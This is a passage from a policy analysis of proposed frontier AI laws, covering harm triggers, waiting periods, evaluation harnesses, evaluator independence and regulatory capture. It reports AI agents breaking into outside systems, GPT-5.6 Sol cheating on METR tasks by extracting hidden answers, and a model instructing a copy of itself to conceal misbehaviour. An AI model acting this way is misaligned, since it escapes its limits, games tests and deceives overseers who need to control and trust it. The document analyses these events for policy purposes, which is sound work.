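Each condition in the draft excludes some dangers, as three invented models show. The first model has a 90% chance of helping to kill 40 people next month, which is too small a danger to meet the draft's conditions. The second has a 1% chance of helping to kill 10,000 people at some point in the next two years. Its expected death toll is 100, compared with 36 for the first, but a judge might not call the danger imminent. The third would help criminals defraud pensioners of $5 billion without any cyberattack, so the draft would not cover the cause of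 the danger.

Mother Jones criticised the draft for leaving out fraud and smaller numbers of deaths. Excluding fraud is easier to defend, because courts can punish fraudsters and order them to return money. It is harder to explain why the government should have to leave a model running when the number of deaths falls below the threshold. A drafter who wants to avoid halting models over minor risks could lower the death threshold and keep the requirement of strong evidence.

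The trigger for reporting should be much lower, since reporting takes little effort and doesn't stop anyone from using a model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Mowshowitz says any reasonable person would want this reported, although it caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage. The draft partly meets this objection. Cimino says it requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, as the agents did.

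Under the EU's AI Act, the duty to report incidents depends on one definition, and this trigger has caused trouble. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason. A trigger based on an event, such as a model entering a system without permission, is less ambiguous than one based on how much damage might follow.

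### Is the draft tailored or just weak?

The draft's most criticised clauses are the harm trigger, the need for a court order and the ban on other agencies. They weaken the draft but don't tailor it to one company, because they don't describe any firm's practice and would protect OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic. A rival that complained about the draft would probably want its other duties loosened too, which would weaken it further.

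A clause that applies equally to every developer may still be worth more to one of them. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Firms A and E from the earlier example each have $20 billion in annual revenue, so either would lose about $1.15 billion if a suspension stopped all sales for three weeks. Suppose the chance that the government wrongly suspends a firm's models in a given year is 20% for A and 2% for E. The expected loss is $230 million for A and $23 million for E, so a clause that prevented wrongful suspensions would be worth ten times as much to A.

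That gives A a stronger motive to ask for the clause, but it is also a public reason to have it. A government that can shut down one developer for political reasons could use the threat to make every developer obey. The remaining question is whether the clause needs to be so restrictive.

Cimino compared the court procedure with those for urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz answered that workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He argued that the comparison therefore supports a faster procedure than the draft's, as he read it. He would have the government halt a model first, then let the company quickly challenge the decision in court.

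A drafter could let Commerce halt a model for ten days if it gave written reasons, after which the order would lapse unless a judge extended it. The government could then act on the day it learned of a danger, though a wrongful halt would still cost A about $550 million in revenue. The drafter should also add a line telling the judge to consider the harm that might follow from refusing an order, which would answer Calvin's objection.

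Amodei's essay of 30 November went well beyond the draft. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises it as proposing that regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and that states could go further than federal law. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, contrasts the essay with the draft that Anthropic had given to congressional staff six weeks earlier. Cimino had said in October that some of Amodei's ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether it could write them as law. Only the draft has clauses to review, so a reviewer doesn't need to decide which document better reflects the company's real position.

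### A legal waiting period

The same essay proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their own successors. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, probably with an exception for safety work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and may extend it.

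Since 60 days is more than four times as long as 14, the proposal doesn't match Anthropic's practice, and the company would have to change what it does. As with the outside assessments, though, Anthropic could still gain if the wait cost its competitors more. One difference is how often each company finishes a new model. If every new model starts a wait, this is the share of the time for which a company couldn't use its latest model to develop the next:

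| Time between new models | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 16% | 67% | 100% |
| 180 days | 8% | 33% | 50% |
| 360 days | 4% | 17% | 25% |

A company that produces a model every 90 days bears four times the burden of one that produces a model every 360 days. If the wait were 90 days, the faster company could never use a model for this work while that model was its newest. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If each had started a 60-day wait, the first wait would still have been running when the fourth model came out. If only a "significantly more capable" model counts, there might have been a single wait, so the definition of that phrase could affect Google more than the number of days.

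The definition also affects whether the rule favours leaders or followers. If the wait applies only to a model that beats every existing model, the leading developer has to stop while those behind it continue. If it applies to any model that beats its own developer's previous one, every developer has to wait, and a follower loses time it might have used to catch up. Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so 60 days is a large part of a typical lead.

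Critics have made both charges. Freedom Bunker paraphrases Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, as saying that rules like these let incumbents "close the club behind them". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion column, reprinted a post accusing Anthropic of wanting competitors to wait while it caught up. Amodei denies that he wants to hold back small companies, writing that the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Hot Air replied that Anthropic's sample legislation sets the compute threshold at only 10^25 operations. But the June framework also has revenue and spending tests, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains, and a small start-up would meet neither. Tech Trenches makes a better version of the complaint, that a lab still trying to reach the frontier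 would have the same overheads as Anthropic but a fraction of its money.

The reviewer also has to ask what a 60-day waiting period would achieve. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds the wait to a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but they suggest that a wait of this length would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain from pacing.

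The wait is also meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. For that purpose, a fixed number of days is a design requirement. A company would comply if it left the model untouched for 60 days, but not if it examined the model thoroughly in 30 and then used it. A performance requirement would forbid using the model to build the next one until the developer had completed certain safety tests. But developers would then be under pressure to finish the tests quickly, and regulators can count days more easily than they can judge a test. A drafter could require both the tests and a short minimum wait.

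Checking even a count of days requires access to records. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic checks its 14-day period or publishes a log of how the company uses a new model. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research under the exception. A legal duty should go further and require developers to record every research job that uses the model. Otherwise, a company could describe most of its research as safety work.

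### Duties that assume a hosted model

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly offer hosted models, which run on computers that they control or rent. A company that hosts a model can monitor requests, block users and withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this for copies that other people run. If a rule requires every developer to review suspicious requests within 24 hours, as the invented screening clause does, an open-weight developer can't comply however careful it is.

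Such a rule favours developers of hosted models, but there is a good safety reason for it. Monitoring can reveal dangers that tests before release missed. Suppose a developer learns after 30 days that its model helps people make a biological weapon. If the model is hosted, the developer can withdraw it that afternoon. If 10,000 people have downloaded the model and 95% delete their copies on request, 500 copies remain, and the people who want to make a weapon are the least likely to have deleted theirs. They can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

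Shutdown powers raise the same problem. A court order under Anthropic's draft could stop an open-weight developer from offering its own copy of a model, but it could not stop everyone else from using theirs. Cimino said the revised draft would make it clearer that states may regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. If a state required developers to be able to shut down every copy, it would in effect ban open-weight frontier models. Legislators may decide a ban is right for some models, but they should debate it as a ban rather than pass it as a technical detail about shutdowns.

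For less dangerous models, a drafter can look for other ways to achieve the purpose of monitoring:

- The developer could host the model for three months and study how people misuse it before publishing the parameters.
- Testers could receive the parameters and a budget for removing the safeguards, so that the test covers what a malicious user could do.
- The developer could remove dangerous material from the training data, as Developer B does, and have testers check that retraining doesn't easily restore the ability.
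- Companies that host the published model for customers could monitor those customers and cut them off.

The second of these is a harder test than a hosted model would face, because a hosted model's users normally can't remove its safeguards. The added danger justifies the harder test, though an open-weight developer might call it unfair. None of the four makes it possible to recall a model, so they are equivalent only if the tests give enough confidence that nobody will need to. Above some capability threshold, the tests may no longer give that confidence.

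A waiting period can put open-weight developers at a disadvantage. Suppose a law makes a developer wait 60 days before using a new model to build a successor, and the developer publishes the model on the day it finishes training. If the law binds only the developer, its competitors can download the model and start building on it at once. The drafter could apply the wait to anyone above the coverage threshold who uses the model, or have everyone's wait begin on the day of publication. A foreign competitor could still ignore either rule, which gives the developer a reason to delay publication until its own wait is over.

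## Choosing the tests and the people who run them

Many duties on frontier developers depend on tests of, for example, whether a biologist can get dangerous instructions from a model or whether a new model is "significantly more capable" than the last one. The results depend partly on how the evaluator sets up and scores the test. Two measurements from 2026 show that these choices can change whether a model crosses a capability threshold.

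### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one test harness and 99.9% with another.

The lower score came from the Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the developer's own tools for managing long tasks. For Astra, these tools preserve its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

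ARC Prize used different reasoning-effort settings for the two scores, but that explains very little of the gap. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none".

A law that imposed extra duties on models scoring above 80% would therefore cover Astra when it is tested with one harness but not the other. Legislatures are unlikely to use puzzle games to identify dangerous models, but evaluators also have to choose a harness when they test whether a model can carry out any long task on a computer, such as breaking into a network.

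ARC Prize publishes both results because the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it. The adapter result is usually more useful for a capability threshold, since a customer who wants to misuse the model can use those tools too. But evaluators should not test one company's model with its own tools and a competitor's without them. TNW admits that its own coverage made a similar mistake. It compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored on the Standard harness.

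OpenAI had already contested the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how scores rose when the company retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. A company wants a high score on a public benchmark, but it would want a low score on a test that triggers legal duties and might then defend the plainer harness. A rule can remove that temptation by letting evaluators use any tool available to customers and counting the highest score they get.

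### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon". According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this is the length of task that the model can complete half the time, calculated from its results on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that length here means the time a person would need. The model itself might finish a ten-hour task in 20 minutes.

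When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR could count these attempts as successes, discard them or count them as failures. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 70% if METR counts cheating as success and 57% if METR discards those attempts, but it falls below 50%, to 40%, if METR counts cheating as failure.

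The same choice changed Sol's result dramatically. The last column applies an invented law that imposes extra duties on any model with a time horizon of at least 40 hours:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Position against a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
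| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Above |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement, and 270 hours is well beyond what its tasks can reliably measure.

The law would also have to specify how to treat uncertainty. Under the first two methods, Sol would be exempt if the duties began only when the whole interval was above 40 hours, but covered if they began when any part of it reached 40 hours. With METR's usual method, the interval's upper end is exactly 40 hours, so changing "at least 40 hours" to "more than 40 hours" could exempt the model again.

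Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to measure how much work a model can do, because finding the answer doesn't show that the model could have produced it. In a legal rule, though, this method means that the more a model cheats, the lower its measured time horizon and the lighter its developer's duties. Counting cheating as success avoids this problem but exaggerates the model's ability to do long tasks. If the threshold concerns hacking, breaking into the test's hidden files is itself relevant evidence.

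METR dealt with the problem by also considering other test results from OpenAI and the general trend in AI. These suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, so METR concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. A law could likewise require a closer investigation whenever reasonable scoring methods put a model on different sides of the threshold.

### How a test can favour one developer

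A developer that helps build a test may do well on it for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose Developer A supplies 60 of the 100 attacks in a test of safeguards, and the pass mark is 88. A's model stops 57 of its own attacks and 32 of the other 40, so it passes with 89. Developer B's model stops 51 of A's attacks and 34 of the others, so it fails with 85, even though it did better on the attacks that neither company wrote. An evaluator can catch this by recalculating each result without the attacks that any covered developer supplied.

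Evaluators still need some help from developers. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding system, Codex, and an evaluator without such a guide might underestimate what the model can do. The help becomes a problem when one developer's advice determines how evaluators test other developers' models.

A test can also favor one company's tools. If a law required evaluators to use a harness that preserves hidden reasoning between requests, it would suit OpenAI's service but might not work with a competitor's. The public reason for the requirement is to test the model as its users would run it, so the law can state that purpose and let each developer propose suitable tools. The evaluator should check that customers can use those tools, and should also run a common harness for comparison.

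Some developers give evaluators more access than others, which can make the more open company look worse. For its evaluation of Sol, METR received the model's raw chain of thought, a record of its reasoning, and information about incidents inside OpenAI, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Suppose two developers each have 20 such incidents, and an evaluator finds 18 at the first, which opens its logs, but only two at the second, which gives the evaluator the same access as customers. Under a rule that counted incidents, the second developer would appear nine times safer.

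METR more sensibly found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared the Sol incidents, and said it might worry more about a future model that appeared to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The FRONTIER Act bill would reduce the difference in access by requiring very large developers to give their IVO any records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The IVO's report would have to describe any material limits on its access.

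### Licensing evaluators under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill, would let evaluators propose their own methods, and the government would decide which evaluators are good enough. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the licensing rules.

An organisation that wants to become an IVO would then submit a plan. The House bill requires the plan to list the applicant's benchmarks and methods and explain how the applicant will keep them up to date, prescribe corrections, and check that developers make them. The applicant must also give the technical qualifications of its staff and name any subcontractors. This leaves room for several kinds of test, which helps protect against tailoring. The Under Secretary should still ask how an applicant's methods would work on each covered company's models, including open-weight ones.

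Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The bill does not define that independence. If it is interpreted strictly, anyone who has worked for a developer or accepts free use of its models might be excluded, which would leave few people with the necessary skills. A consulting firm that earns most of its money from one developer's other contracts might get a licence under a looser interpretation. The licensing rules must cover conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report their sources of funding, so the Under Secretary would decide most of these questions.

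Each very large developer would choose its IVO from those with a licence. The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to report what they find.

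This threat is less likely to deter an IVO that expects nobody to discover its mistakes. The bill also protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except when their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Without some protection, a single disaster could bankrupt an evaluator, and few organisations might accept the work. But with this much protection, an IVO that is merely careless risks little beyond losing its licence.

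Finally, the Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on how many IVOs have licences, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out of the market and what threatens their independence. The first report would be due a year after the bill becomes law, before any developer has to retain an IVO, so the office could warn Congress if only one was available. Developers would then be unable to shop around, but a developer whose model didn't suit that IVO's tests could not turn to another.

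### Paying evaluators

The bill lets a large developer pay the auditor for its ordinary annual audit as long as the payment does not depend on the results and neither has a financial interest in the other. It has no similar clause for IVOs and leaves their payment to the licensing rules. Anthropic's AEGIS draft reportedly takes the same approach to outside evaluators as the bill does to auditors.

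An evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on the result still has a reason to keep its client happy. Suppose an evaluator earns $4 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for eight more years. A harsh report that created a 50% chance of losing the contract would cost the evaluator $16 million in expected revenue, even if the developer never mentioned that risk. The developer can also ask several evaluators about their methods before hiring one and choose the one likely to be the most lenient.

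Financial auditors have had the same conflict. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and $27 million for other services, so an unfavourable audit could have put $52 million a year at risk. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. An AI law needs a similar ban, because a developer could otherwise reward an evaluator with consulting work.

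A reviewer should also ask how large any contract is. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion column in The American Conservative, claims that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, $200 million a year is far more than the several million dollars that Brundage and colleagues estimated for the most thorough audits, and Anthropic should explain what else the money pays for.

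### The dispute over METR

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that frontier developers accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a company. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* quotes him as saying they should have "employee-like access" to verify safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon endorsed it. According to a CNBC report from October, republished in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, the companies had not decided who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to.

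The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) reports that, around the same time, Anthropic announced that METR would spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Sacks has more generally accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.

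The most serious allegation is about METR's funding. The American Conservative says that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, also alleged that Anthropic shares donated by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help pay for METR through Coefficient Giving and a related foundation, Good Ventures. Protos reported the allegation but did not verify it.

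METR says it relies mostly on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. Its published donor list includes Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, but not Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. The list doesn't disprove the allegation, because it ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds without naming their contributors. METR could resolve this by naming every donor above a certain amount.

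Moskovitz replied that his foundation held all of the Anthropic shares and that he did not benefit from them personally. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said that the shares had not gone to his organisation. Moskovitz's reply addresses the suggestion that he is enriching himself, but a foundation can also have a financial interest in a company. Forbes estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic. A 0.8% stake would be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May valuation.

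METR's rules on donations used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half its funding. METR still accepts large amounts of free model use from developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Evaluators need to use the models they test, but METR also uses the free access for its own research, so a developer could make METR's work harder by withdrawing that access.

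Critics also point to METR's staff, which El Destape says includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Blaze repeats a New York Post report that Paul Christiano, whose organisation METR grew out of, was once Amodei's housemate and colleague at OpenAI. Barnes worked at OpenAI too. These connections are a reason for METR to disclose its staff's friendships and former employers, but they don't show that anyone changed a result.

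METR's published work is better evidence of how it treats Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR has also published vulnerabilities that its staff found in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised a later METR assessment as questioning Anthropic's methods while agreeing that the risk was low.

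In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that the estimate came out as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The estimate is weaker evidence of METR's independence than its criticism of the risk report, because rapid progress also supports Amodei's argument for regulation.

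The limits on what METR can publish are a bigger problem than its alleged donors. Anthropic redacted parts of the November report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

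OpenAI had a similar power over the evaluation of Sol, because METR had signed a confidentiality agreement and needed approval to publish. METR said that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions or tone. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. On the available evidence, METR reaches its own conclusions but lacks the legal protection that an official evaluator would need.

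Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risks go further. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by a writer associated with the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies and shift the burden of proof away from the companies. A licensing law could meet the second objection by requiring the developer to show its model is safe enough, rather than requiring the evaluator to show it is dangerous.

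Embedded evaluators would also need employees to speak to them freely. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed it had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, a law should protect employees who give an authorised evaluator information relevant to the evaluation.

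### Defining independence without choosing the evaluator

A drafter who wants to avoid paid evaluators might copy METR's policy and ban all payments from developers, but that would make it hard for other evaluators to compete. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as they do in established industries. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but a new organisation may not find donors so easily. A law that required commercial contracts, on the other hand, would exclude METR.

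The law could instead limit how much of an evaluator's income may come from any one developer, counting free model use as income at its market price. It could also require the evaluator's large donors to disclose shares in covered companies. A donor's stake in Anthropic would be a reason to keep the evaluator from testing Anthropic's models, but it could also bias the evaluator against OpenAI, since an unfavourable report on OpenAI might raise the value of Anthropic's shares. The evaluator might have to turn down work on both companies. Smaller holdings may only need to be disclosed, because a stricter rule could disqualify nearly every evaluator whose donors own a broad investment fund.

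### Stopping developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator

Suppose a model has a serious flaw and the government has licensed five evaluators. Their chances of finding and reporting it are 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 30%. If they make mistakes independently of each other, the choice of evaluator has this effect:

| Who carries out the assessment | Chance that someone reports the flaw |
|---|---|
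| The most lenient evaluator, chosen by the developer | 30% |
| One evaluator, assigned at random | 66% |
| The two most lenient evaluators, chosen by the developer | 72% |
| The most lenient evaluator, plus another assigned at random | 82.5% |
| Two evaluators, assigned at random | 89.5% |

Random assignment more than doubles the chance of finding the flaw without the expense of a second assessment. Real evaluators often use similar methods and would miss some of the same problems, so a second evaluator would add less than these figures suggest. Random assignment can also give an evaluator a model it doesn't know how to test. The regulator could avoid this by choosing at random only among evaluators with the right expertise.

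Financial auditing provides little direct evidence on random assignment, because public companies generally choose and pay their own auditors. Environmental audits provide better evidence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the existing system, plants chose and paid their auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more accurately, and the plants reduced their pollution.

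The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved alone. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a company's precautions against a bioweapon are adequate. But the conflict of interest was the same as when a developer hires its own evaluator.

A central fund prevents a developer from directly rewarding a lenient evaluator, but the formula for contributions can still favour one company. Suppose Firms A and B from the earlier example need assessments costing $36 million a year in total. If they split this equally, each pays $18 million, which is 3% of B's revenue and 0.09% of A's. If they contribute in proportion to revenue, B pays about $1 million and A about $35 million, or 0.17% of revenue each. A could fairly complain that it was paying for most of B's assessments, so the law might combine a modest fixed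 fee with a share based on revenue.

Congress used pooled money differently after Enron. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors and funded it mostly through fees on public companies, but let companies keep hiring their own auditors. An AI regulator could similarly repeat a random sample of each evaluator's tests. This would cost less than testing every model and would give a careless evaluator more reason to worry about its licence than the small chance of a disaster does.

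Government testing removes the commercial conflict, because a public office has no client to lose. It may be the only option when a test involves secret information about weapons. However, the office would need expensive staff and close access to the companies, and a government that wanted to punish or help a developer could influence the result. Such interference would be harder if the office had to publish its methods in advance and a developer could ask for a second test by a licensed evaluator.

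Licensing several evaluators gives developers an alternative when one method doesn't suit their models, and it allows for new methods. It also spreads sensitive information more widely. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though METR believed they had not reached anything sensitive. A regulator therefore needs to check an evaluator's security before giving it access to an unreleased model. This requirement could exclude small evaluators unless the government provides a secure place for them to work.

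### A single standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for frontier AI. Sacks attributes the idea to both Hassabis and Amodei and calls it "FINRA for AI", after the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under government supervision. Sacks said the new body would not really be self-regulating, because it would report to the government and approve models before release, according to remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that it would become "pure regulatory capture". Supporters of the proposal might describe the body's powers differently. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei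 wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

A queue forms if developers submit models faster than the body can test them. Two teams that each take 30 days to test a model can test about 24 models a year. If developers submit 30, six are still untested at the end of the first year, and the next developer has to wait about three months. Like Amodei's waiting period, these delays would most hurt companies that release models often. The law could require the body to publish its waiting times and to add teams when waits exceed a set limit.

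A single body would stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, but one unsuitable test could then keep a competitor's model off the market everywhere. Hassabis's idea would be safer if the body only wrote the tests and the government randomly assigned each developer a licensed evaluator to run them. More evaluators could then join as demand grew, and a developer could ask the body to accept an equivalent test.

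The law should let developers help write the tests, but it should not let them hold a majority of the votes or pack a meeting with new members the way the steel companies did for the vote on plastic conduit.

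## Deciding who drafts the text and on what record

Limiting developers' votes doesn't help much if one of them wrote the text being voted on. But drafters of frontier AI rules need to know what developers know, so a reviewer can rarely object to a company's involvement in itself. The reviewer can more usefully find out what the company asked for, what changed afterwards and who else the drafters heard from.

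### What research shows about company influence

*How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* draws on 17 interviews from January and February 2024. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

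Agenda-setting (influencing which problems and solutions officials discuss) came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy came up in 13. Ten interviews covered influence over academic research, and nine covered companies' control of information. Seven covered the media, and seven covered the status of technical experts and executives. Only one person raised information overload, the problem Wagner described.

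A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would spare them new spending and force competitors to meet the same standard. This is close to specification tailoring. But only three interviews dealt with companies using AI policy against competitors. One interviewee thought companies weren't yet seeking such an advantage because they hadn't commercialised their products. The largest developers have since done so. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

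The counts show the number of interviews in which interviewees treated a channel as important, not how often companies use it or whether it works. The sample wasn't random, and the interviews took place before any American state had a frontier AI law.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues held by Trinity College Dublin, sorts the possible channels into 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The researchers counted 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

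The results depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in 3% of the 75 Reuters articles they found through a systematic search. The taxonomy also includes conduct that may never affect a rule, such as exaggerating what AI can do. The taxonomy is a good list of things to look for, but Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

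In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 written comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from federal agencies. They analyzed the 2,664 that remained after removing very short comments, duplicates and supplementary material. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many.

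Businesses therefore did not overwhelm agencies with citations, at least in these comments. But a company can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and an agency may find that information the hardest to check. Commenters of every kind also cited themselves, and 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses, accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations. A drafter should look for independent support for an advocacy group's figures as well as a company's.

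Tran and colleagues could not measure the comments' effect, because many of the requests had not led to a rule. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency's reference to a comment is therefore poor evidence that the comment influenced the rule.

A company may not have caused a change it asked for. Suppose a company requests ten changes and the drafter makes six. If the drafter would have made five of them anyway, because other people wanted them or the original was a mistake, the company caused only one. None of these three studies can identify which changes would have been made anyway. A drafting history provides better evidence, because a reviewer can compare dated requests with successive versions of the text, but it still can't show what would have happened without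 the company.

### SB 1047 and Anthropic's letter

California's SB 1047 left an unusually good record. As of June 2024, the bill would have created a Division of Frontier Models to oversee developers' safety programmes, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill but would if the legislature made all of Anthropic's proposed amendments.

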